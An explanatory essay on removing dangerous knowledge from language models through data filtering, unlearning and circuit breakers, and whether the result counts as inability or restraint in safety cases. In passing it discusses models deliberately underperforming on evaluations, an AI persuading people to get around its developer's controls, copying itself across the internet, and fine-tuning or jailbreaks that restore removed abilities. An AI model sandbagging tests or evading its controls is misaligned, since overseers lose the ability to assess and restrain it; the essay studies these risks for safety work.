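# Capabilities removed from AI models by unlearning or data filtering: inability or restraint?

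## How capabilities are taken out of language models, and why the name matters

Capability removal means deliberately making a language model worse at one thing, usually knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Developers mainly do this by keeping the relevant text out of the training data (data filtering) or by training the finished model further until it stops showing the knowledge (unlearning). Either method can produce a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge but does about as well as it otherwise would on most other tests.

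People disagree about how to describe such a model. It may be unable to do the dangerous thing, as a person who never studied chemistry is unable to run a synthesis, or it may be restrained, meaning that it still has the ability but something blocks its use. The choice of word matters in practice because a developer who calls a model unable needs different evidence, and usually fewer precautions, than one who calls it restrained.

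### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network a very large body of text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Nobody enters facts by hand. The weights come to encode some biology, for example, because that helps the network predict the next word in a great many biology papers. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers (Bengio, Clare and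 colleagues, 2026).

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that deleting information from a model is harder than deleting an entry from a database, because there is no clean way to find and remove the part of the weights that holds a given document.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. It adjusts the same weights by the same kind of procedure, but starts from what the model has already learned. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape a model's behavior. People rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This is how a chatbot comes to be polite and to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning takes much less computing than pretraining, which makes it easier for a developer to remove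 a capability, but also easier for anyone else who can fine-tune the model to try to restore it.

Suppose a user asks a model for the combination of a particular safe and does not get it. This could happen for several reasons. The model may be able to state the combination but refuse because fine-tuning has trained it to decline such requests. A cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak") may still get the number. Or the model may write the number out, and a separate program that checks its output may block it. This filter works while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but someone who runs a copy elsewhere can leave it out. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, run and modified.

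The remaining possibilities lie in the model's weights. The developer may have suppressed the knowledge, so that the combination is still there in some form but further training keeps questions from bringing it out. Or the training data may never have included the combination, so the model never learned it. In both cases the user sees much the same thing, a wrong number or a muddled answer rather than a refusal. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models, says that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses.

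### Data filtering, unlearning and circuit breaking

Data filtering happens before the model is trained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, describes a two-stage pipeline. First, a text search checks every document for terms typical of sensitive biology, about 6,000 of them by EleutherAI's count, and keeps any document with fewer than two, which was over 90% of the collection. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and discard only those it rates as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge, which uses less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. For most of the text, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, 8.42% of the documents, because they preferred losing harmless pages to keeping harmful ones. They then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the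 filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. The models had the same design and the same amount of training, so differences between them can be attributed to the filtering.

Unlearning acts on a model that already has the knowledge. It developed around privacy law. A person may ask a company to erase their data, and retraining a whole model for each request would cost far too much, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to undo the influence of particular documents. In safety work, the target is a subject instead of one person's records. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as a system that no longer exhibits or retains the knowledge in a chosen body of examples and performs as before on everything unrelated. The developer therefore prepares a forget set, the text whose influence should go, and a retain set, the text on which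 performance should stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, called CUT. It compares the network's internal activity when a prompt casts it as a novice in some field with its activity when a prompt casts it as an expert, and takes the difference as a direction. It then trains the network so that text from the forget set produces activity shifted towards the novice end, while penalising any change in the activity produced by text from the retain set.

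Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The method retrains a model to divert and scramble the internal activity that leads to harmful output, so the answer breaks off or turns to nonsense. The researchers contrast it with refusal training, which leaves the harmful internal states accessible to anyone who gets past the refusal, and with input filters, which only reduce the model's exposure to attacks.

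The definition that Barez and colleagues give says "exhibits or retains" because a model can stop exhibiting what it still retains. Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different goals, and that people who treat them as interchangeable end up confused about what unlearning can deliver. They use "suppression" broadly, for anything that keeps content out of a model's outputs, including filters. In the narrower sense that matters for unlearning, suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but out of reach, whereas removal leaves no trace of it there. The natural comparison for testing removal is a never-trained baseline, a similar model that never saw the forget set. Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep that phrase in quotation marks because a model may still infer, from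 the rest of its training data, things that no single document states.

By this standard, filtering has an advantage over unlearning. If the filter caught everything, the filtered model is the never-trained baseline, which an unlearned model can at best come to resemble. But filters don't catch everything. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering at this scale is expensive and error-prone, that the web contains many languages, and that whether a page is harmful depends on context. For example, a virology paper that might help an attacker was presumably written for people who make vaccines. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who later discovers that something else should have been removed must either repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, or turn to unlearning.

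### The WMDP benchmark

A developer needs a test to tell whether removal has worked, and much of the research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, built by Li and colleagues. It is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The total differs between versions of the paper, with 4,157 questions in one and 3,668 in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

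Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average. A score far below that would be suspicious, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them so reliably. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on the biosecurity part without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest answer. They therefore built two stricter tests from that part. One keeps 868 questions, leaving out those that three other language models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

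The questions test proxy knowledge, which is harmless to publish but tends to go together with dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues sort what a model might know into three bands. Green is general biology or computer security, which they want models to keep. Red is directly hazardous knowledge, such as a recipe for a weapon. Yellow lies between the two and includes expert-level virology. WMDP consists entirely of yellow questions, in the hope that a model without yellow knowledge will also lack red knowledge. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a student of gene therapy would also need to know. WMDP excludes red questions because a public list of them with answers would help attackers, and parts of it might break American export-control law.

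Li and colleagues checked whether the proxy tracks the hazardous knowledge it stands in for, using 122 biosecurity questions they had set aside as too sensitive to release while writing the benchmark. Two models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence for the proxy, at least in biosecurity and for one unlearning method. It is weaker evidence of what a model could help someone do, because WMDP measures factual knowledge. As O'Brien and colleagues note, real assistance with a biological weapon may also take other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images.

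The scores before and after unlearning give an idea of what successful removal looks like. With CUT, the model Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. On MMLU, a general exam across many school and university subjects, it fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The larger Yi-34B fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on biosecurity and from 45.8% to 29.2% on cybersecurity, with a somewhat larger drop on MMLU, from 72.9% to 69.0%. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but Zephyr-7B did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, so unlearning also removed some harmless introductory knowledge.

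Li and colleagues conclude more from low scores than from high ones. A model with a high score may not be dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. They write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help. This second inference seems safe for a model that nobody has tampered with. It is less safe for a model whose developer has just trained it on closely related material until it did badly, because the score would be just as low if the training had only kept the model from using the knowledge in its answers as if it had removed the knowledge from the weights.

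### Safety cases and the inability argument

This becomes a practical question in the safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The practice comes from other industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to British nuclear power in 1965. The developer has the burden of proof, and the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The threshold for "safe enough" can be a number. In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people.

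*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could give that an AI system is safe, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond under any circumstances, for example because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. In a control argument, the robber could steal it if free, but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is capable and free but firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security firm and relies on its manager's assurance that the diamond is safe; the counterpart is a credible AI adviser that vouches for other AI systems.

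For removed capabilities, the important distinction is between inability and control. To argue inability is to claim that the AI system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, and even if its weights were public. A control argument requires only that the system could not do so given the measures in place, which in everyday language are restraints. This assumes that the weights are secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without those restraints.

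The split between control and trustworthiness continues an older dispute in AI safety. One side holds that a sufficiently capable AI can be safe only if its goals are good, because it would get around any restraint. The other side has worked since the field's early days on restraints such as "boxing", which confines an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few guarded channels.

An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues set it out, needs each of the following to be true:

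1. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) has identified the strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if there were no restrictions.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, such that a system which fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at making it succeed, for example on demonstrations by humans.
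4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever capability the system has for these tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the AI systems it stands in for.

One of their examples of a proxy task is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development, similar to those in WMDP. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same type of argument for cyberattacks. It starts from models of how the harm could occur, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies the settings for testing those tasks, and links the results to the main claim.

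The fine-tuning requirement is the main source of difficulty. Clymer and colleagues include it because a model can have more ability than ordinary questioning shows. Careful prompting sometimes raises performance a lot, and a more advanced system might underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning can bring out ability that is already present, but it can also teach. If a model starts to answer virology questions after further training on virology papers, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or supplied new knowledge, and the higher score alone isn't enough to tell which. This ambiguity seldom does much harm when a model was always weak, but the verdict may depend on it when a capability has been removed.

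### One model, two descriptions

Suppose a company's new model scores 70% on a biosecurity test that measures proxy knowledge. The company had already decided that any score above 50% calls for extra safeguards. It applies some form of removal and tests again, and the model scores 27%, with general performance nearly unchanged. The company wants to sell access to the model online, let customers fine-tune it, and perhaps publish the weights after a year.

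If the model is now unable to help with biological weapons, the company only has to show that its tests were good to deal with this risk. It doesn't need to screen customers or filter answers about biology. The weights would not help a thief make such weapons, and publishing them would not add to the risk.

If the model is instead only restrained, 27% is its score with the restraint on, and the company has to explain what keeps the restraint in place. Any customer with permission to fine-tune the model might remove it, and the weights need protection against theft. Clymer and colleagues, who list unlearning among control measures, say that a developer could keep verifying during deployment that the model has not reacquired the knowledge. Publishing the weights also looks much worse. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights once they are released, so the company would permanently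 give anyone with a reason to remove the restraint the chance to do so.

A company that mistakes a restraint for an inability switches off safeguards it needs. The opposite mistake wastes money on unnecessary safeguards and may keep a useful model from laboratories and hospitals that could have run it themselves. The test score isn't enough to tell the two apart, since the company could have got its 27% by filtering the data and training a new model from scratch, by unlearning, or just by training the model to pick letters at random whenever a question mentions a virus. Hardly anyone would call that last model unable, but people disagree about the other two, and developers already have to decide which description fits real models.

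There are three main answers. The first is that removal makes the model unable, so the inability argument applies just as it would to a model that had always been too weak. The second is that removal is a restraint inside the weights, which the developer must defend like any other control measure. The third is that neither word fits on its own, and that calling a model unable requires stating the conditions under which this holds and the data, computation and skill someone would need to restore the capability to a given level.

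## The view that removal makes a model unable

People who hold that removal makes a model unable usually begin by comparing it with a model that refuses. Persuasion or further training can draw information out of a refusing model, but a model without that information can't provide it, even when every safeguard is gone. O'Brien and colleagues start from this contrast in their post for EleutherAI. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and a co-author of the post, had long been interested in whether AI could be kept from helping with a biological weapon simply by never teaching it how.

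The comparison depends on a view of fine-tuning that Stephen Casper, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, had set out in a December 2023 post called *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*. Casper argued that fine-tuning rewards or penalises what a model writes but leaves the knowledge behind it mostly unchanged, so nothing in the training pushes the model to forget. The post cites experiments in which as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training, and others in which harmless examples did. Casper wanted models in high-stakes settings to have only the knowledge their job requires, partly to protect against failures nobody had thought to test for. It is now common to describe safety training as a thin "wrapper" around unchanged abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, uses this description to explain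 why researchers turned to data filtering.

Casper put the view most plainly in *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Deep Ignorance* results. Because the team had removed the knowledge from the start, Casper said, the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Taken literally, this is too strong, because the filtered models' scores rose when the team trained them on biology papers, though they stayed below those of the unfiltered model. The experiments fit better with a weaker reading, that the weights held little knowledge for the extra training to recover, so the models had to learn the subject from that training.

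### The argument in four premises

The holders of this view don't lay it out formally, but the argument seems to run as follows:

1. A dangerous capability requires knowledge. Helping someone make a pathogen, for instance, takes particular facts and laboratory methods.
2. A language model's knowledge comes from its training data.
3. A model that never trained on the relevant data therefore lacks the capability.
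4. Where a model lacks a capability, nothing is holding that capability back.

If all four are true, the model is unable and the inability argument applies.

The claim that a capability needs knowledge is plausible for pathogens but much less so for bad behaviour in general. Two other teams had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents, whereas insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. The argument therefore applies to what a model knows, and much less to how it tends to behave.

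Skills are harder to trace to particular training documents. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely intertwined with defending computer systems. A model that has learned to program from millions of harmless examples presumably already has much of what an intruder needs, and no small set of documents accounts for that ability.

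The view that removal makes a model unable rests on the premise that a model's knowledge comes from its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes capabilities as a direct distillation of the text a model trains on. It also recalls a surprising result from early work on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2's developers had trained it on English documents, a few of which happened to contain a phrase of French, and found that it could produce basic French. The result is consistent with that premise, since the French was in the data, but it shows how little data may be enough and how thorough a filter has to be.

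Knowledge gained after training is a bigger problem for this view. A user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, the model can find one with a search tool, and a strong enough model might work out the answer from harmless facts. Evidence on retrieval and reconstruction therefore tests this second premise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, since their filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt.

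Rathi and Radford provide some of the clearest evidence on whether a model lacks a capability when the relevant data is left out of its training. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtered it out of a training collection, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their most precise filter removed individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) instead of whole documents. With this filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With a document filter, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8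 billion weights is very small by current standards.

Casper and colleagues, however, mention a test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and they suspect that the details of the method matter a good deal. Still, when the filter is good, the premise seems to hold fairly well right after pretraining. For the inability argument to succeed, the model must also keep failing after someone has tried to teach it. Fine-tuning tests on filtered models check whether it does.

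The last premise is close to a definition. A model without a capability has nothing to hold back, so the old worry that a capable AI will get around whatever confines it doesn't apply. But it is hard to tell whether a particular model lacks the capability or only fails to show it. Researchers can't yet determine this from the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied the mechanisms that separate deep ignorance from shallow ignorance. Researchers instead rely on an inference that several earlier papers had proposed, that a model which still fails after many different kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal machinery for the task. Relearning tests on unlearned models use a second inference, that a capability which returns after a little training was probably there all along. The way developers and safety frameworks count a removed capability doesn't test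 any of the premises, but it shows who is prepared to act on the conclusion.

### Does unlearning count?

Under a strict version of this view, a model is unable only if it never learned the material. A broader version also includes models that learned the material and lost it through successful unlearning.

In 2024, Li and colleagues gave an early statement of the generous version of this view, writing that unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge even if someone jailbreaks them. They had some evidence for this, since neither adversarial prompts nor a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the network's internal activity) recovered the knowledge after unlearning with their method, CUT. They also had a practical reason to prefer unlearning to filtering. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model may put the missing knowledge back, but a company that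 keeps the weights on its own servers can apply unlearning after the customer's training and before anyone uses the model.

This version rests on the sensible idea that we should judge a model by what it can do now, not by its history. Someone who studied Latin at school and has forgotten all of it can't read Virgil, and neither can someone who never took a class.

Many people who accept the argument for filtered models reject it for unlearned ones, mostly for empirical reasons. Rathi and Radford hold that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists in a base model (the model as it comes out of pretraining). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can reverse removal after pretraining with negligible computation, while reversing data filtering takes orders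 of magnitude more. In the Latin example, the lapsed student usually relearns the language much faster than a beginner learns it, which suggests that the student retained some of it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for the same thing in language models. They took a model that had an unwanted capability, Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another, and trained it until its outputs matched, almost perfectly, those of a model that had never learned it. No unlearning method could do better than this in outward behaviour. Yet when the researchers trained both models on the subject, the one that had learned it before did so again significantly faster than the other. This counts against the generous version, because a model can get a perfect score on every question-and-answer test of unlearning and still have the knowledge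 in its weights.

The same researchers also found a case that falls between the two versions. They applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then trained a second network, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The second network learned the unwanted subject much more slowly than the first relearned it, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The developer has used unlearning, but the deployed network never held the knowledge. A supporter of the strict version seems to have little reason to object to calling it unable. "Never learned it" seems to be a rule of thumb for "has no trace of it in the weights", and a method that reliably left no trace would remove most of the reason for being strict.

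Showing that a method leaves no trace would take a lot of testing. Casper's post, *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, lists what should be true of a model without bioterrorism knowledge. It should fail an exam on making new pathogens in ordinary conversation, in a rarely used language or under a jailbreak. It should still fail after fine-tuning on a small amount of relevant data. Nobody should be able to train a probe on its internal activity to tell whether a described procedure would work. It should be safer than an ordinary model instructed to pretend not to know, which Casper regarded as a low bar. It should also fail the exam with papers on the subject in its prompt, although Casper thought just finding an answer in the supplied text was probably fine. Filtering may not meet that last requirement, so the list also challenges the strict version of the view.

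### Ignorance that teaching can cure

One objection is that ignorance produced by a filter is easy to reverse. The missing papers still exist, many of them in public, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it on them. If restoring the capability takes only a download and some computing time, it seems misleading to call the model unable.

People who hold this view can reply that teaching can remedy natural ignorance too. Someone who has never studied Portuguese can't translate a Portuguese contract, even though they could take classes. A small model that has always been bad at virology might also improve after training on virology papers, yet it is the standard example of a model that is unable. So the possibility of teaching can't be what distinguishes engineered ignorance from natural ignorance.

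Supporters of this view can also point to the kind of training data needed to restore an ability. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopedia articles chosen because it has nothing to do with biological threats. The circuit-broken model, which had learned the biology, quickly regained the ability, while the filtered models did not improve at all. An ability that returns after training on unrelated text can't have come from that text. By this test, the circuit-broken model still had the knowledge and was only restrained from using it, whereas the filtered models would have to be taught it.

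This is a good answer to the claim that curable ignorance is never inability, but it doesn't settle how much the inability matters. Suppose the person who knows no Portuguese is fluent in Spanish. They still can't translate the contract, but they may be a few months away from being able to instead of a few years. A filtered model is more like the Spanish speaker, because its developers have tried hard to preserve its general biology and its other abilities. A model that was always weak in a subject tends to be weak in neighbouring subjects too. A developer also can't meet the fine-tuning requirement of the inability argument just by pointing out that people who need lessons are unable until they have had them.

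O'Brien and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They call their models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, don't expect filtering to survive an arbitrary amount of good training data, and hope that resistance will be enough against people who have little data. Their conclusion depends on the type of release. For models whose weights stay private, they see their work as progress towards safety cases based on inability. For open-weight models they claim only "useful – but not unbreakable – safeguards". "Safeguard" is a slightly odd word for missing knowledge, and it suggests that even researchers who argue that filtering leaves a model ignorant think partly in terms of restraint once anyone can modify the weights.

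### The later warning from Casper and O'Brien

Casper and O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, were more guarded by March 2026, when their paper with other colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, appeared in a journal. It says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process onerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, the team had believed that attackers might struggle to get good training data, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars to assemble. The later paper says it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is, and estimates that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also lists protection against knowledge supplied from outside as an unsolved problem for models that anyone can modify, so filtering alone is not enough to make an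 open-weight model safe.

Companies may nevertheless treat removal as if it made a model unable. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers could be rewarded for superficial safeguards. Developers also often don't report how much data they filtered, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the developer's statement that it filtered the data.

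That statement can be true of a model that is far from ignorant. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, and it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it did not call the model unable. Its stated goal is much more modest, since a model can meet it while remaining very good at hacking.

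## The view that removal is a restraint

Clymer and colleagues distinguished inability arguments from control arguments and classed removal as control. Their list of control measures includes "unlearning", which also covers data filtering, along with isolating a system from the outside world, having other models monitor its inputs and outputs, and checking its reasoning for dangerous plans.

They describe removal as a repeated procedure. The developer first removes the dangerous facts by filtering or unlearning. While the system is in use, the developer fine-tunes it on question-and-answer sets about the subject to see whether it has relearned the facts. If it has, the developer resets its memory or erases the knowledge again. This makes most sense for a system that keeps learning during use. In one of their examples, a system that can't help with biological weapons trains on hundreds of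 conversations with biology professors and infers the steps it was missing.

They rate every argument in their catalogue on three scales: practicality (how soon a developer could use it), maximum strength (how much confidence it could give at best), and scalability (how capable a system it could still cover). For removal, the ratings at the top of the entry differ a little from those in the text below. Practicality is moderate at the top and moderate to strong in the text, while maximum strength is moderate at the top and weak to moderate in the text. On their scale, weak arguments offer only supplementary evidence, and moderate ones have to be combined with others of similar strength to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Scalability is rated strong in both places, the highest rating, which means the argument would still apply to AI systems whose work humans can't reliably check.

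The rating for strength is low because many dangerous strategies need no particular facts. A system might get around its developer's controls by persuading the developer, or someone else, to help it. Clymer and colleagues think it might be impossible to erase the skill of persuasion without damaging the model's general reasoning. The rating for scalability is high because some strategies do need facts. Some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowing something about the server's operating system, however clever the attacker is.

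Clymer and colleagues give dangerous capability tests, their example of an inability argument, nearly the opposite ratings, strong for strength and weak for scalability. They expect an AI that can automate half of all cognitive work to have some dangerous capabilities too, such as the ability to earn money and copy itself across the internet.

This probably explains the placement. They have in mind a capable system that may work against its developer, who keeps a few pieces of knowledge from it. In their story of the robber and the diamond, this system would be a robber who is fit, skilled and free but hasn't been told where the diamond is. Most people would call that a precaution against a capable thief. Intelligence agencies similarly restrain their own staff by sharing secrets only with those who need them.

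### The same test for inability and control

The definitions in the same paper don't support the placement very well. An inability argument requires the system to fail suitable tasks after fine-tuning and with every restriction lifted, whatever the reason for the failure. A filtered model that failed the tasks under these conditions would count as unable, just like a model that had always been too weak, and the developer could leave the filter out of the safety case. The check in the removal routine is also a fine-tuning test, so each time the model passes it, the developer has more evidence of inability.

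Clymer and colleagues describe control measures as "protocols and software that restrict how AI systems interact with the world". A monitoring program fits that description, but a data filter doesn't, because the filtering is finished before the model interacts with anyone.

The point about persuasion shows that a model without dangerous knowledge of biology could still cause harm in other ways. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a safety case in their scheme deals with each unacceptable outcome separately. A developer could therefore argue inability for biological weapons and control for everything else.

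### Capability control and stunting

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, also groups removal with restraints. One of those colleagues, David Krueger, also co-wrote *Safety Cases*. The paper defines capability control as setting and enforcing limits on what a model may do, by inhibiting or erasing particular abilities so that neither ordinary users nor attackers can bring them out. It sorts the methods into three layers. The first shapes the training data and includes data filtering. The second changes the model's weights or internal activity and includes unlearning. The third puts guardrails around the finished model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs.

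They want to keep capability control separate from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since a request that is fine in a classroom may be criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control is meant to set limits that hold in every context. For example, a model should not give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, no matter who asks or why.

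Removal is therefore grouped with guardrails, which everyone would call restraints. But "inhibiting or erasing" covers two different things, which Siddiqui and colleagues go on to distinguish as suppression and removal. Guardrails and methods that steer a model's internal activity while it runs can only suppress capabilities, because they don't change the weights. Training on examples of refusal or on people's ratings also mostly suppresses capabilities. Data filtering and some kinds of unlearning could remove them, although the researchers cite evidence that unlearning may leave traces that later re-emerge. They regard certifying that a capability is absent, rather than just undetected, as an open problem.

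Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models, where users can undo much of the other two layers. This suggests that they don't see filtering as just another guardrail. But they concede that perfect removal may not be achievable, because knowledge in a large model is diffuse and interconnected. They argue that making a capability harder to bring out still stops most attackers, whose resources are limited. One could defend a lock in the same way, so to that extent their view leans towards restraint.

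This grouping is older than today's language models. In the chapter "The Control Problem" of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides ways to keep a superintelligent AI safe into motivation selection, which shapes what the AI wants, and capability control, which limits what it can do. He lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing confines the AI, incentive methods give it reasons to cooperate, and tripwires shut it down at signs of danger. The fourth, stunting, limits "the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information", for example by running it on slow hardware.

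Data filtering closely resembles stunting, which Bostrom doubted would work well because an AI stunted too little might work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software. He also thought it unsafe to give a superintelligence facts about only one narrow subject. From a collection of data on peptide chemistry, it might infer what instruments chemists have and how they make them, and it might even learn something about the state of human science from what the collection left out. Bostrom concluded that it would be imprudent to rely mainly on withholding information, though some forms of stunting might be useful as auxiliary measures during development.

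Part of this worry concerns superintelligence, which is a much harder case than a model that knows no virology. The dilemma of stunting an AI too little or too much also assumes that a developer has to stunt the whole system at once. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, asks whether the right amount is easier or harder to find if an AI has many capabilities at different levels. Rathi and Radford's small models lost medicine but kept their other subjects, which suggests that it may be easier.

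Bostrom's list supports the restraint view less than it seems to. Bostrom describes stunting as limiting the AI's "internal capacities", whereas boxing and incentives work through its surroundings. In the language of safety cases, boxing is control, while a radically stunted AI, which Bostrom calls "certainly safe", is a case of inability. Capability control includes both, so classifying removal as capability control doesn't settle whether it is a restraint or an inability. The distinction between the AI and its surroundings can also be unclear. According to a summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, limiting an AI's data overlaps with boxing that restricts the flow of information.

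### Does the origin of an incapacity matter?

The simplest argument for calling removal a restraint is that the developer imposed it. Unlike an infant's inability to walk, the filtered model's lack of virology knowledge results from someone's decision.

Yet most of what a model can't do results from somebody's decision. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2 as a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its developer chose how large to make it. Similarly, a company that wants a legal assistant might train a model only on court judgments. The model would lack knowledge of virology, even if the company never thought about viruses. If a second company arrived at exactly the same weights by filtering virology and much else out of a larger collection, it would be odd to call the first model unable and the second restrained, since both would pass and fail the same tests and respond in the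 same way to fine-tuning.

Unlearning researchers disagree about a related question, whether to judge a model by its training history or by its behaviour. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one never trained on a precisely specified forget set. Most safety work instead starts from a policy about what the model should not do. Somebody then has to decide, for instance, whether forgetting how to make bombs covers only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. Yoon, Jun and No class the WMDP paper's method and circuit breaking as obfuscation, which makes a model unreliable on chosen subjects, and hold that the WMDP benchmark measures suppression.

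A model that learned from the forget set can still meet this standard if nobody can tell it from one that didn't, so the model's actual training history isn't decisive. Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the information. Yoon and colleagues accept that if the same information appears elsewhere in the training data, both the baseline model and the unlearned one should be able to provide it.

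Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that unlearning should focus on what a model outputs rather than on what data it was trained on. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but has a certified guarantee against revealing it to a model that never saw the data but may still reveal private facts about that person. One reason is that a model's training history is a poor guide to what it will do. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures still drew the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants on request. An image classifier retrained without certain pictures recognised them only 33% of the time, compared with 84% for the original, but the right label was on its shortlist of plausible answers about as often as before. Claims about training history are also hard to check. They cite a proof that,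 under idealised conditions, a developer can forge a training record so that a run on one set of data looks exactly like a run on another.

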